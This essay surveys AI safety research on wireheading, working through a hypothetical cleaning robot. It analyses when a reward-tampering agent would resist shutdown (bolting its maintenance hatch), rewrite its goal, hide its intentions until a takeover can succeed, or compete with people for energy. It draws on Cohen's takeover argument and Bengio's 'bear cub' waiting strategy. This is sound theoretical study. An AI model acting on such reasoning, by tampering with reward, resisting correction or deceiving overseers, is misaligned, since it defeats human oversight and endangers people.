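They compare this with a second definition, in which a dead agent enters a state it can never leave and receives the same percept forever. If the reward in that state is 0, each policy's value is the same under both definitions. Nobody has to program the zero into the agent, because ending the sum of rewards at death gives the same total as adding only zeros afterward.

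Two theorems follow for an agent that knows how its world works and always has some action whose value isn't zero. The agent will not take an action that leads to certain, immediate death if rewards are never negative, but it takes such an action whenever one is available if rewards are always negative. The theorems cover only certain death, but the robot example shows the same reversal for smaller risks. At a reward of −1 per step, the robot's expected total is −91 without the bolt and −500 with it, so it does better without the bolt, and better still by switching itself off, which gives it 0.

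Adding the same constant to every reward normally doesn't change which future an agent prefers, because futures of equal length all gain the same amount. But if the agent can die, some futures are longer than others and include the constant more times, so the constant can change whether the agent prefers to stay in operation.

Engineers have seen this effect in ordinary training. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, trained small neural networks to imitate an expert in grid worlds where an episode ended once the agent reached a goal. A second network supplied the reward by scoring how closely the agent's moves resembled the expert's. When this reward was always positive, the agents failed to finish the task, because finishing would have stopped the reward. When it was always negative, they tended to end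 the episode by the quickest route. In the simpler worlds, reaching the goal was the only way to end an episode, and agents learned to reach it even when the reward was a constant negative number, which gave no information about the task. In worlds with other exits, such as a strip of lava or a door of the wrong color, they learned poor strategies.

Training pushed these agents in the direction the theorems would suggest, and for the same reason, since they received no reward after an episode ended. But the agents were not calculating the value of death, and the designers had ended the episodes on purpose.

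*Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* (De Asis, Elsayed and He, 2026) gives a way to cancel the effect. A designer who adds a constant $c$ to each reward must also add to the final reward the discounted sum of every $c$ the agent would have collected if the episode had never ended. The constant then adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to the return however long the episode lasts, so it doesn't change the ranking of policies.

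If an agent sets its own reward to the maximum, the value of staying in operation depends on what that maximum is. When rewards range from −1 to 0, the maximum is 0, so a robot that has rigged its counter perfectly gains nothing by staying on and has no reason to fit a bolt.

Keeping all of a self-rewarder's rewards below zero helps only if the agent can destroy itself before it can change the reward scale, or if something it can't alter enforces the upper limit. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest a similar safeguard, a "tripwire" agent that wants to die and will destroy itself once it is capable enough, before it can improve itself further. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous, and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself is a hard design problem. A scale from −1 to 0 is also often just a convention in the program that computes the reward. An agent able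 to overwrite the stored number, as in Dewey's case, could write a 1 there, or $10^{16}$, and from then on it would have a great deal to lose by being off.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, question whether missing probability should be read as a chance of death. A program that stops making predictions may just be a poor hypothesis, and they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of dying. They propose treating it as ignorance about what comes next, and they study an agent that assumes the worst. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the worst continuation is 0 forever, which has the same value as death, so the agent behaves as before. If rewards run from −1 to 0, the worst continuation is −1 forever, so the agent no longer has a reason to welcome the end of its predictions. Adding a constant to every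 reward then changes the value of every plan by the same amount, so it no longer reverses the agent's preferences.

Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone does not justify such pessimism. Still, the self-preservation that Dewey's argument needs holds under either interpretation, whereas the suicidal agent arises only if we count the missing probability as death.

Their paper also contains a small "perilous" world that helps show how a self-rewarder differs from other agents. One action safely gives a reward of 1, while the other gives 2 but half the time ends the agent's life before the reward arrives. Rewards halve in value with each step of delay, so always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. The agent therefore plays safe, but it would take the risk if the reward for doing so were more than 3. Ordinary agents often face choices like this, and a high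 enough reward can lead them to accept a danger. A robot whose counter already receives the maximum can't get a higher reward, so a risk is worth taking only if it makes the robot safer later.

### What an agent learns from surviving

The analysis so far assumes that the robot knows its hazard. A real robot would have to estimate it, and Martin and colleagues found that the estimate is biased in one direction.

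The argument compares the hypothesis that the agent can die, which is true in the real world, with a hypothesis in which the agent never dies but all percepts keep their relative probabilities. Each time the agent survives a dangerous step, the second hypothesis becomes more credible, because it gave survival a higher probability. Only the agent's death could count in favor of the first, and the agent can't learn from that. Over time, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the path it actually takes goes to zero, whatever the true chance is.

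Suppose the true hazard is 0.01 per step and the robot begins by giving the two hypotheses equal odds. Each step it survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous world by 0.99, so after 300 steps they are about 1 to 20. At the start, the robot would have given up as many as 137 steps of reward for a single now-or-never offer of complete safety. After those 300 steps it would give up only 30, because its lucky survival has led it to underestimate the danger.

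This is less of a problem for Dewey's argument than it may seem. A self-rewarder that lasts long enough would stop bothering with protection, but that overconfidence takes a long time to build up if the agent begins with sensible beliefs. A robot that has seen technicians dismantle other robots should find it very unlikely that it alone is exempt. If it starts with odds of a million to one against being exempt, and the hazard is the same 1% per step, it needs about 1,375 uneventful steps to reach even odds. Its chance of surviving that many is about one in a million, so almost every such robot would be switched off long before it came to believe that it was safe.

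The effect also applies only to dangers the agent exposes itself to. Martin and colleagues describe an agent that can stay where it is or jump off a cliff. It never jumps, so it never gathers evidence that jumping is harmless, and it can keep believing that a jump would kill it. They conclude that AIXI learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that nothing could kill it.

The same goes for the hatch. If a robot left it open and the technician happened not to shut the robot down on any visit, the robot would gradually stop treating the visits as a threat. A robot that bolted the hatch before the first visit would have no such experience to learn from, so it would keep the hatch bolted.

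## What the agent changes: its reward signal, its senses or its goal

The robot in the corridor rewarded itself by writing a 1 into its own memory. If its designers had based the reward on camera images, it could instead have taped a photograph of a clean floor over the lens. It could also have edited the part of its software that makes it seek reward, or broken its planner in a failed attempt to do so. The floors stay dirty in every case, but the resulting machines would have very different reasons to care about the technician's visit on Monday.

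### Changing only the signal

Writing 1s changes only the rewards that the planner adds up. The camera still shows the corridor, and the robot's model $P$ still predicts the technician. Dewey had these conditions in mind, and his conclusion follows from them, within the limits set by patience and hazard. The robot now has reason to protect both its operation and its rigged counter.

It also has no reason to tamper with its senses. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, draw diagrams of what an agent's actions can influence. In their diagrams, an agent whose reward does not depend on its observations has an incentive to tamper with the reward but not with the observations.

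The gridworld demonstration in *AIXIjs* seems to suggest the opposite. The agent plans six steps ahead and begins by searching a maze for a tile that dispenses reward. Once a tile that rigs its rewards is within six steps, it stops searching and heads straight there. After that, according to the caption, it "loses interest in doing anything useful as every action is bliss".

Nothing in the maze can switch the agent off or restore its old rewards, so all its actions have the same expected total reward, and it would gain nothing by protecting itself or its new rewards. The agent resembles the addict of the popular picture, but the demonstration could not test what such an agent does about a threat. It did confirm that a planning agent will take its reward directly when it can, which Dewey and his opponents both expected.

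### The delusion box

Dewey's conference also heard a more formal treatment of self-reward. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, place a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's senses. If the world sends the observation $o^e_t$, the agent receives

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

where $d_t$ is a program that the agent supplies as part of its action. To begin with, the box passes everything through unchanged. The agent doesn't know at the start that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to become as confident of this as the argument needs. They then ask which of four kinds of agent would use it.

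A reward-seeking agent gets its reward as part of its observation, so it can program the box to set that part to 1. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without the box. Per step, using the box is worth at least $p$, and not using it is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once

$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

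An agent that earns 0.6 a step from honest work needs to be about 71% sure.

A goal-seeking agent scores 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, which can happen only once, and the score halves with each step of delay. The box can supply the right observations at once. If faking success takes one step and real success takes five, the agent will try the box even if it thinks the chance that the box exists is only slightly above 1 in 16.

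A prediction-seeking agent cares only about making correct predictions. It keeps getting the real world wrong, so it programs the box to repeat a simple pattern.

The knowledge-seeking agent has nearly the opposite goal. It seeks a history that it considered improbable, because such a history rules out many hypotheses about its world. (Formally, its utility is $-\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the probability it gave to the history $h$, and it looks only at one step a fixed distance ahead.) The box can show the agent only the output of a program the agent wrote itself, which teaches it little. Ring and Orseau argue that the agent will not use the box consistently.

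That last result depends on what the box can produce. Hibbard (2014) explains in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that the agent may prefer the real world if both the box's programs cannot randomly generate all observations with equal probability and the agent cannot predict its environment. Experiments in *AIXIjs* suggest why randomness matters. Two agents that sought improbable observations became fixated on a source of noise and stopped exploring, while a third, which sought information about its world, explored normally. The first two might well have become fixated on a box that produced static.

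Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" backed by "arguments", which Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, describes as formally written but incomplete as proofs. Their argument about the knowledge-seeker covers an idealized agent that already knows its true environment, and they only expect a learning agent to act similarly. Their argument about the reward-seeker is stronger. Once the agent is confident that the box exists, there is little to dispute in the inequality, but a real agent might not become confident of that.

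Majha and colleagues later tested several kinds of tampering in an extended version of *AIXIjs*. In one variant, the special tile made the agent see itself surrounded by gold wherever it went. In another, the tile changed the function that turned situations into rewards. Their agents sometimes missed the chance to tamper, but those that planned far enough ahead took it consistently.

### When the agent can die

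So far the agents have had nothing to lose by using the box. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. Each action now also includes the code the agent proposes to run next, and the environment returns the code the agent will actually run.

They compare the reward-seeker with a "survival agent", which scores 1 at each step if its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. To make the comparison exact, they allow only two programs, the reward-seeker itself and a "simpleton" that always takes the same action, sets the box to output 0 and keeps itself in place. They also assume that the reward-seeker still receives true information about the world alongside its faked reward.

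While the original code runs, it programs the box to give a reward of 1. Once the simpleton has replaced it, the reward is 0. So, for an agent that acts in the best possible way,

$$r_t = 1 \iff c_{t-1} = c_0$$

where $c_0$ is the original code and $c_{t-1}$ is the code that was running one step earlier. The right-hand side is the survival agent's score. Both agents look equally far ahead, so the best behavior for one is the best behavior for the other.

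This is the nearest thing to a derivation of Dewey's footnote, and it comes from the same conference. But it describes an agent that already knows how its world works. For one that has to learn, Ring and Orseau say only that similar behavior is a reasonable assumption. The argument also depends heavily on the simpleton's zero, which makes replacement the worst possible outcome. The theorems of Martin and colleagues show how an agent's preference for staying alive can reverse when rewards are negative.

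Allowing only two programs also hides the difference between keeping the reward and keeping the exact code. If more programs were available, the robot would welcome new software that planned better and still wrote 1s to the counter.

Survival doesn't always require expansion, either. Ring and Orseau argue that a survival agent will stop exploring in some environments. If the agent thinks it likely enough that a certain action deletes its code for one step before restoring it, it never takes that action again, so it can't discover that the danger has passed or was never there. A robot with the same caution might shut itself in a storeroom and never learn that there are solar panels on the roof. It would still have a motive to resist the technician, but it wouldn't gather energy and space without end.

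### Deceiving oneself while watching the door

Ring and Orseau note that the reward-seeker, unlike a human drug user, can still reason and receive information. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker can't watch for danger while using the box, because they have to replace what they see with observations of their own making.

Ring and Orseau suggest two likely outcomes for the goal-seeker. It may first find a safe state, perhaps by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then use the box there for as long as it needs, or it may reach its goal without using the box. The prediction-seeker is worse off because it makes prediction errors whenever it learns about a threat, and they think this may make the box very tempting.

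The robot with the photograph over its lens is in the same position. It has to see the hatch to bolt it, and while it sees the hatch it doesn't see a clean floor, so fitting the bolt now really does lose it 100 steps of reward. The patient robot was willing to give up that much, so it fits the bolt first and then puts up the photograph. An impatient robot puts up the photograph right away. Once the photograph is up, neither robot can defend itself against anything it hasn't prepared for.

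A more capable robot would avoid the problem by sending the fake image only to the program that calculates its reward and keeping a working camera for itself. It would get the same reward at each step and be more likely to keep receiving it, so it would prefer this arrangement wherever the hardware allows. In effect, it would be controlling its reward signal rather than deceiving its own senses.

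The knowledge-seeker also has reason to survive, since a simpleton learns nothing. But survival alone doesn't satisfy it, and Ring and Orseau argue that it can't be reduced to a survival agent. They recommend it as the most suitable of the four designs for a general AI. Hibbard objects that it could still take unintended instrumental actions. An agent that wants to learn everything can use telescopes, laboratories and power stations, so a design that avoids self-delusion may want more of the world's resources than a self-rewarder does.

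### A goal that every outcome satisfies

The robot could also leave its counter and camera alone and change what it wants. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that chooses both an ordinary action and its next utility function at every step. A utility function is a rule that gives each possible history a score from 0 to 1. In the paper's example, an AI that plays chess through a text interface discovers a bug that lets it type a command to make its utility function return 1 whatever happens on the board.

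Whether it types the command depends on how it values the future. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent:

- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
- An *ignorant* agent scores the future with its present utility function, but it predicts its later actions as if changing itself made no difference to them.
- A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, and it correctly predicts how its altered self will act.

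In symbols, leaving out the histories that each function scores, a hedonistic agent maximizes the expected value of $u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \gamma^2 u_{t+3} + \dots$, while the other two maximize that of $u_t + \gamma u_t + \gamma^2 u_t + \dots$

There is a theorem for each type of agent. For the hedonistic agent, switching to a function that always returns 1 is optimal, because it brings the total to $1/(1-\gamma)$, the highest possible. The ignorant agent calculates the same value whether or not it modifies itself, so it may modify itself for no reason. The realistic agent makes only harmless modifications, meaning that on the path it actually follows, its later selves keep choosing the best actions by the original function. A realistic chess AI would not use the command, because it can foresee that a future self with a perfect score for every move would play worse chess.

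Hibbard had already proved a weaker version of the last result, for an agent that changes itself only when the change is a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues let the agent break ties in any way. All three of their theorems assume that the agent can make any modification at any time.

Dewey's agent counts as a realistic agent whose utility is the reward it receives, because $P$ covers what the machine will do after an alteration, including one the agent makes itself. Such an agent won't replace its goal, but it will still rig its counter, because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, the theorem covers changes to the utility function and not to the percepts that go into it. The result strengthens one of the premises that Dewey barely argued for, that taking control of the reward does not change how the agent chooses, since the agent would have a reason to keep choosing the same way.

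But Everitt and colleagues associate the hedonistic pattern with reinforcement learning, which optimizes the score of each step as it comes. A system built on that pattern might rewrite its goal, so what it would do afterward matters.

### Is there any motive left?

Everitt and colleagues give two possible answers. The worse one is a survival agent that cares only about continuing to enjoy its perfect scores. They call computer viruses a very simple example, and a clever survival agent could be much harder to stop. The milder answer is an agent that doesn't care whether anyone shuts it down. They leave open which conditions lead to which agent, but we can work out much of that from the robot's numbers.

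Whether the robot resists shutdown depends partly on how its planner scores the time afterward. Martin and colleagues defined death in two ways. If death ends the sum, the robot with the rewritten goal expects a total of 91 with the hatch open and 500 with it bolted, so it prefers the hatch bolted. If a dead agent instead stays forever in a state it can't leave, the new utility function gives that state a 1 like every other. At a discount factor of 0.999, the total is then 1,000 either way, so bolting the hatch gains it nothing. The two definitions agreed as long as the death state scored 0, but they give different results once the rewritten goal scores it 1.

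The model of Everitt and colleagues has no shutdown, because the interaction between agent and world never ends. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls such agents "eternal" and notes that death does not exist for them. If someone switches one off for repairs, it experiences only a gap. A rewritten robot that reasoned this way would let the technician switch it off.

The agent might still object to the technician restoring its old utility function. A hedonistic agent evaluates each future moment with the utility function it will have then, so restoring the old one would lower its later scores. Everitt and colleagues hint at this when they say the chess AI would only need to stop people from changing its function back, though they analyze only the changes an agent makes to itself. If the agent instead judged the whole future by its present function, which gives every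 outcome the same high score, it would have no reason to object.

| Utility function used to score the future | If time after shutdown scores 1, the machine tries to prevent | If time after shutdown scores 0, the machine tries to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| The one it has now | nothing | shutdown |
| The one it will have by then | restoration of its old goal | shutdown and restoration |

Only one of the four combinations produces a machine that is content to do nothing. In the combination below it, the machine loses nothing by being off but loses something by being repaired, so it would rather be run over by a forklift than have a technician make it care about floors again.

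A hedonistic agent that sees no loss in shutdown would not delay rewriting itself into an idler to arrange its protection first, because the rewrite already gives it the maximum reward. If it fears being restored, it will still fear that after the rewrite and can act then.

An agent that cares about its future reward now, but would stop caring once it changed its goal, has reason to secure that reward first. Take the robot that follows formula (1), with its counter already rigged. If it turns itself into an idler at once, its expected reward is 91. If it keeps its goal and spends 100 steps fitting the bolt while the rigged counter keeps running, its expected reward is about 227, with roughly 61 coming during the work and 166 after it. So it fits the bolt before doing anything to its goal. With the bolt in place, changing its goal would bring no extra reward, and would lower its expected reward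 if any danger remained that a working planner could deal with. If such an agent ever did become idle, it would probably have bolted the hatch first.

### Why it does not just decide that it is safe

Fitting a bolt is work, and the robot can edit its own memory. It might seem simpler to delete its belief in the technician.

Formula (1) gives this plan a poor score because the robot evaluates it with the beliefs it has *before* the edit. The robot predicts that, once calm, it will leave the hatch open and the technician will come anyway. It therefore expects a total reward of 91 from the edit, against 227 from fitting the bolt. After the edit it would expect 1,000, but that confidence doesn't raise the plan's score because the formula adds up only rewards.

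The answer would change if the reward depended on what the agent believed. Designers might have good reason to build it that way, because a robot that loses reward whenever it sees dirt can simply shut its eyes. If its reward depended on its model of the room, as in Hibbard's proposed remedy, shutting its eyes wouldn't convince it that the dirt had gone. Majha and colleagues point out that such a robot might edit the stored belief directly, or replace the routine that updates its beliefs with one that treats everything as evidence of a clean floor. They consider it unclear whether an agent that updates its beliefs by the laws of probability would have an incentive to do this.

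Even then, the robot gains only by falsifying the belief that its reward depends on. It would be convinced that the floors were spotless but would still have good reason to keep an accurate view of the technician, unless its designers had also rewarded it for feeling secure.

### Breaking the planner

The remaining possibility is that the robot accidentally overwrites some of its planning code while reaching for its counter. The counter may keep receiving 1s, but the robot no longer compares actions, so it stands in the corridor until its battery runs out.

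Ignorant agents are the most exposed to this, because their calculations don't distinguish a change that spares the planner from one that ruins it. According to Everitt and colleagues, agents are typically ignorant if their designers assumed that actions can never affect the agent itself, as in AIXI's original definition. Their examples of self-modification include a Mars rover that damages its computer by running into a rock.

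A realistic agent can make the same mistake if its picture of its own hardware is wrong. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* compares this to a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and may get shot while drying their hair. But the agent in Dewey's footnote is ultraintelligent, and such errors should become rarer as its knowledge of itself improves. If a machine kept breaking itself, its owners would also presumably repair the fault and restart it, so the machines that stay in service would tend to be those that can reward themselves without damage.

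Changing the reward signal supports Dewey's view, and so does deceiving the senses if the agent is patient enough to secure itself first. Breaking the planner supports the view that the machine would be harmless. Rewriting the goal can support either view. It makes the machine indifferent only if the planner judges the future by its new function and counts being switched off as no loss. An agent that follows formula (1) and understands its own hardware would choose to change the signal, because that gives it full reward and leaves it able to defend that reward. A harmless agent would have to plan in some other way or make a mistake.

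## How much security and how many resources it would want

Dewey concluded that an ultraintelligent self-rewarder "could be highly detrimental" to human interests. A robot that did no more than bolt its maintenance hatch would only inconvenience a technician, so for Dewey to be right, the machine would have to keep seeking more security long after the hatch was shut. Dewey's footnote doesn't explain why it would.

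*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) offers a much fuller argument. It starts with an agent that has not yet worked out where its reward comes from and ends with that agent competing with people for energy.

### The box and the camera

Michael Cohen explained the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea. Suppose someone has a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. No such box exists, but imagining one removes the problem of measuring what people want, so any remaining problem must have another cause. The owner points a camera at the box, a program reads the digits in the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward. Nobody can give the agent a complete model of the real world,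 so it has to learn which actions make the number go up.

After a while, two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. On the *distal* hypothesis, its reward is the number on the box. On the *proximal* hypothesis, its reward is the number the camera records. The agent can test them by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the lens. If its reward jumps to 1 while the box still displays 0.4, the distal hypothesis is false. Further experiments might show that the reward is the number in some memory cell behind the camera, but none could show that it is the number on the box. Cohen and colleagues write that the agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent", where the referent is whatever the reward was supposed to report.

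In the interview, Cohen gives six assumptions that lead from this setup to a takeover:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people do. An agent that gets 50 tries at each of a series of unfamiliar video games can't do very well otherwise.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it knows when information is worth paying for.
3. It doesn't begin with an overwhelming bias toward the distal hypothesis.
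4. Testing the hypotheses costs it little.
5. If its range of possible actions is rich enough, some way of taking over the world probably exists.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker one at any game it is possible to win.

A patient agent should run the test even if it thinks the proximal hypothesis is very unlikely. Suppose honest work yields a reward of 0.6 per step and controlling the camera would yield 1 per step, with nobody around to object. At a discount factor of 0.999, the agent should give up one step to run the test if it thinks the proximal hypothesis has more than about a 0.15% chance of being true. An agent that counts only its next five rewards would need to be more than 37.5% sure. Cohen accepts that the argument does not apply to sufficiently short-sighted agents. He has also deliberately designed an agent that violates the second assumption, but he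 expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it.

The assumption about bias depends most on the agent's job. A chess program that can only move pieces can form a very simple hypothesis, that it gets reward for winning. The alternative, the proximal hypothesis, involves a planet, a computer and a physical signal that somebody could intercept, and Cohen thinks a rational chess program would never use a move to test it. The proximal hypothesis adds almost no complexity for an agent whose work already requires it to understand computers and cameras.

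Designers might try to train the agent out of it by holding up sheets of paper themselves and pressing a button that means "this reward doesn't count". The agent could then conclude that its reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. That hypothesis is more complicated, and enough exceptions might make it too complicated for the agent to take seriously. Cohen would like people to investigate this, which seems to be the most promising gap in the first half of the argument.

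If the first four assumptions hold, the agent will take its reward directly once it can do so safely. Dewey's footnote starts with such an agent. The last two assumptions address whether the agent can get the resources it wants and why people would be worse off if it did, which Dewey barely discusses.

### From the camera to the power supply

One of the interviewers suggested that the agent could settle for something like sealing itself in with its sheets of paper and keeping people out. Cohen asked what would happen if a comet came. People have a sense that using a lot of energy is bad, he said, but it is unclear how to build that into an agent. If a plan would cut the agent's chance of missing full reward over the next million years from one in a million to one in ten million, the agent picks that plan.

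People would be an obstacle to the agent because they would try to switch it off and because they use energy that it could use. Cohen expects the agent to put all the energy it can get into protecting the physical process that delivers its reward. People would want to keep some of that energy for growing food, and he says it would be bad for them to lose this competition.

He doubts that a milder version of the disaster is likely. An agent that rigged its reward without taking over would be in danger as soon as it did anything that looked bad, so this would be a poor plan for long-term reward. For example, an agent considering quietly overwriting a memory cell could foresee that somebody would shut it down the next day.

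Nick Bostrom described a similar pattern in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, Bostrom treats wireheading as one way for an AI to satisfy the letter of its goal in a way nobody intended. A separate failure, "infrastructure profusion", occurs when an AI turns most of the available resources into equipment for pursuing its goal, at people's expense. Even a very limited goal can lead to this. An AI that wants exactly ten paperclips, and has apparently made them, can always become a little more certain that there are ten, and by its own standard doing so is better than stopping.

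A self-rewarding agent has a goal about as modest as making ten paperclips, but an agent with either goal can always do more to make sure it has succeeded. The paperclip maker needs better measuring instruments to check its count, whereas the self-rewarder needs fuel, walls and spare parts because it is unsure how long its success will last.

The summary also quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who objects that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He is right that intelligence doesn't involve wanting to dominate anyone, but Cohen's agent has no such wish. It takes control only because it calculates that control makes its reward more likely to continue, so a critic has to show that the agent would calculate otherwise.

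Cohen argues that other AIs would not be a reliable safeguard if they too are patient reward maximizers. The strongest could offer the rest maximal reward forever in exchange for not interfering, and they would have no reason to refuse. Two equally strong agents would also do better to cooperate, since one comet defense protects both. Setting one agent to thwart the other would be unstable, in his view, because either might gain an advantage at some point, for example by convincing people that the other meant to harm them.

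The offer to the other AIs works because reward has an upper limit. Two self-rewarders can both have a full counter, so they have little to fight over. By the same reasoning, a self-rewarder should lose little by leaving people alone, unless they threaten its counter or use something it badly needs. How badly it needs anything depends on how much security it already has.

### How fast the returns shrink

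The rigged robot receives a reward of 1 at every step until someone or something stops it, and its discount factor is 0.999. The formula for $V$ gives the robot's expected total reward at any hazard, and that total can never exceed 1,000. The table starts from the robot's original hazard and repeatedly divides it by ten.

| Chance of being stopped, per step | Expected total | Most unrewarded steps it would spend to cut that chance to a tenth | Chance of success it would need before staking everything on perfect safety |
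|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 91 | 154 | 9% |
| 0.001 | 500 | 298 | 50% |
| 0.0001 | 909 | 77 | 91% |
| 0.00001 | 990 | 8 | 99% |

The first two improvements each add about 409 steps of reward. The next adds 81, and going from a hazard of 0.00001 to perfect safety adds only 10. The gains start to shrink once the hazard falls below 0.001, because the robot's discounting already has the same effect as a hazard of that size.

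An agent that looks further ahead continues to value extra security at lower levels of danger. Without discounting and with a million steps left, a hazard of 0.00001 per step gives an expected total reward of about 100,000 out of a possible million. This agent would still take a gamble with a 10% chance of achieving perfect safety, while the discounting robot would require a 99% chance at the same hazard.

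The last column bears most directly on the danger to people, because a takeover is a gamble. At a hazard of 0.01, the robot has so little to lose that it would try almost anything. At 0.00001, it would refuse a plan that had a 2% chance of getting it dismantled, even if success would make it permanently safe. Fighting people for their power stations could easily carry that much risk.

Cohen's own example, a comet defense, has the same structure. If failure means losing everything, reducing the chance of failure from one in a million to one in ten million is worth at most eleven months of reward out of a million years. The agent would want that improvement if it carried no risk, but would turn it down if building the defense had more than about a one-in-a-million chance of provoking an attack that destroyed the agent. On self-modification, Cohen makes the related point that an agent almost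 certain of maximal reward forever has reason to avoid things nobody has done before, such as taking its own computer apart, in case something goes wrong. The same caution should apply to seizing the world's energy, which is also unprecedented.

Each row of the table still leaves the robot something to gain, so the table doesn't show that it ever has enough. The third column often overstates the obstacle, because the robot can usually work on its defenses while receiving full reward. The remaining deterrents are the risk in the work itself and the use of materials that the robot might need later.

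Energy is one of those materials. The robot needs it to keep its counter running, so burning fuel on a fortress reduces the stock it depends on. A discounting robot also doesn't need an endless stock. All the steps more than 10,000 in the future are together worth less than a twentieth of one present step, so fuel for 10,000 steps lets it collect nearly all the reward it values. If a step lasts a second, that is under three hours of fuel. The undiscounted agent with a distant last step has a reason to store far more. The competition for energy that Cohen describes therefore fits agents with very long horizons much better than agents about as patient as the robot.

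### A reward with no ceiling

All of this assumes that the machine's score has a maximum. But in a familiar version of the wireheading story, a machine that has set its score to the highest number its memory can hold seeks more memory so that it can store a higher one. Almost any matter could in principle be turned into memory, so the machine would have a use for almost everything.

Extra memory can serve only as a backup when the reward has a ceiling of 1, but without a ceiling, each additional bit doubles the largest number the counter can hold and therefore the reward, however large it already is. The impatient robot, with its discount factor of 0.9, wouldn't give up even one step of reward for a bolt, but it would give up six to double all its later rewards, and would then make the same trade again.

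If the patient robot can add a bit at least every 692 steps, its rewards grow faster than its discounting shrinks them, and their sum is infinite. Many different plans then have an infinite total, so the formula can't rank them. Dewey's formula (1) avoids this problem because it stops at step $m$, but the total still becomes enormous.

Physical limits wouldn't curb every such agent's demand for resources. No machine can spread faster than light, so the volume it controls can grow at most with the cube of time, and exponential discounting eventually outweighs that growth. This would limit an agent whose reward was proportional to the matter it held, but not one that stored its reward as a binary number, as long as more matter was within reach, because the largest number it could store grows exponentially with its memory.

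An uncapped agent is greedier than a capped one, but also more reckless. Suppose a plan would permanently double its reward if it worked, but had a 40% chance of destroying it. The gamble multiplies its expected total reward by 1.2, so it accepts. Its chance of surviving ten such gambles would be about 0.6%. A capped self-rewarder that was already fairly safe would never take the first one. So the agent with the strongest reason to want the whole planet might also be the most likely to try too early and fail.

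Dewey didn't say whether he meant a capped or an uncapped reward. Much of the theory keeps rewards between 0 and 1. In a real machine, the cap would depend on how the planner reads the counter. If the planner treats every reading above 1 as a 1, the robot gains nothing from a longer number, and rewriting the planner to accept longer numbers would change the robot's goal. An agent that judges the future by its present goal has no reason to make that change. If the planner accepts whatever number arrives, the case for unlimited expansion is much stronger than anything in the footnote, and it has little to do with freedom from interference.

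### Waiting for a safe moment

A capped agent that could take over only at great risk has an option besides fighting or giving up. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) compares such an agent to a bear cub that learns tricks for fish. The training works until the bear is grown and understands that it can take the fish from the trainer's hand. An AI that never had a chance to tamper with its reward during training might similarly reinterpret its past rewards later. It would notice that each time, someone or something had written a high value to a place in memory.

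Bengio and colleagues argue that such an AI would wait until it had a workable plan for taking over, and hide its intentions in the meantime. After taking over, it would want to secure its supply of electricity and replacement parts, which might mean controlling much of human society and the economy.

An agent that discounts future reward loses some value by delaying a takeover, but a better chance of success can outweigh that loss. Suppose the cleaning robot gets a reward of 0.6 per step, and nobody would switch it off while it cleans. Trying to seize permanent control of its counter now would have a 50% chance of success and be worth about 500. If 200 more steps of cleaning would raise that chance to 90%, waiting would be worth about 846. The robot therefore keeps cleaning, and its owner sees only good work during those 200 steps.

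This makes the size of any eventual takeover hard to judge from the agent's early behavior. It also means the agent may never attempt a takeover, however ambitious its plan, because cleaning remains the better option unless its chances of success improve enough.

### Hiding, leaving and making a deal

A self-rewarder with a full counter needs very little to run. It might hide in an unnoticed corner of a data center or, like Omohundro's chess machine, build a spaceship, since space has plenty of sunlight for power and few technicians who could interfere. If hiding reduced its hazard to 0.0001, its expected total would be about 909, and open conflict would be better only if its chance of winning were above 91%.

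Hiding or moving to space is less secure than it looks. Somebody may discover a hidden machine from its electricity use. A machine in space would have trouble getting spare parts, and people on Earth may build another AI that wants its solar panels. Still, Cohen's claim that an agent must take over or be shut off overlooks a machine that people don't notice or no longer have a reason to pursue.

It could also bargain. In *Reward button alignment* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes considers an AI that wants people to press a red button. Wanting the button pressed is different from wanting reward itself, but people could trade with such an AI in a similar way. In his example, a person puts $100,000 of seed capital in an account for the AI and promises to press the button a year after withdrawing $1 billion from that account. The year leaves time to look for crimes and other "funny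 business". Byrnes thinks this could produce a great deal of useful work for as long as the AI can't steal the button or manipulate the person. He also calls it a terrible plan, because the AI would eventually be able to do one or the other.

He thinks it is hard to predict what the AI would do then. It might force people to press the button, drug them until they wanted to, or build a robot to do it. If it could, it would probably want to remove most or all people to stop them interfering. It might instead "domesticate" them into enthusiastic button pressers, so depending on people would not give it a reason to leave them free.

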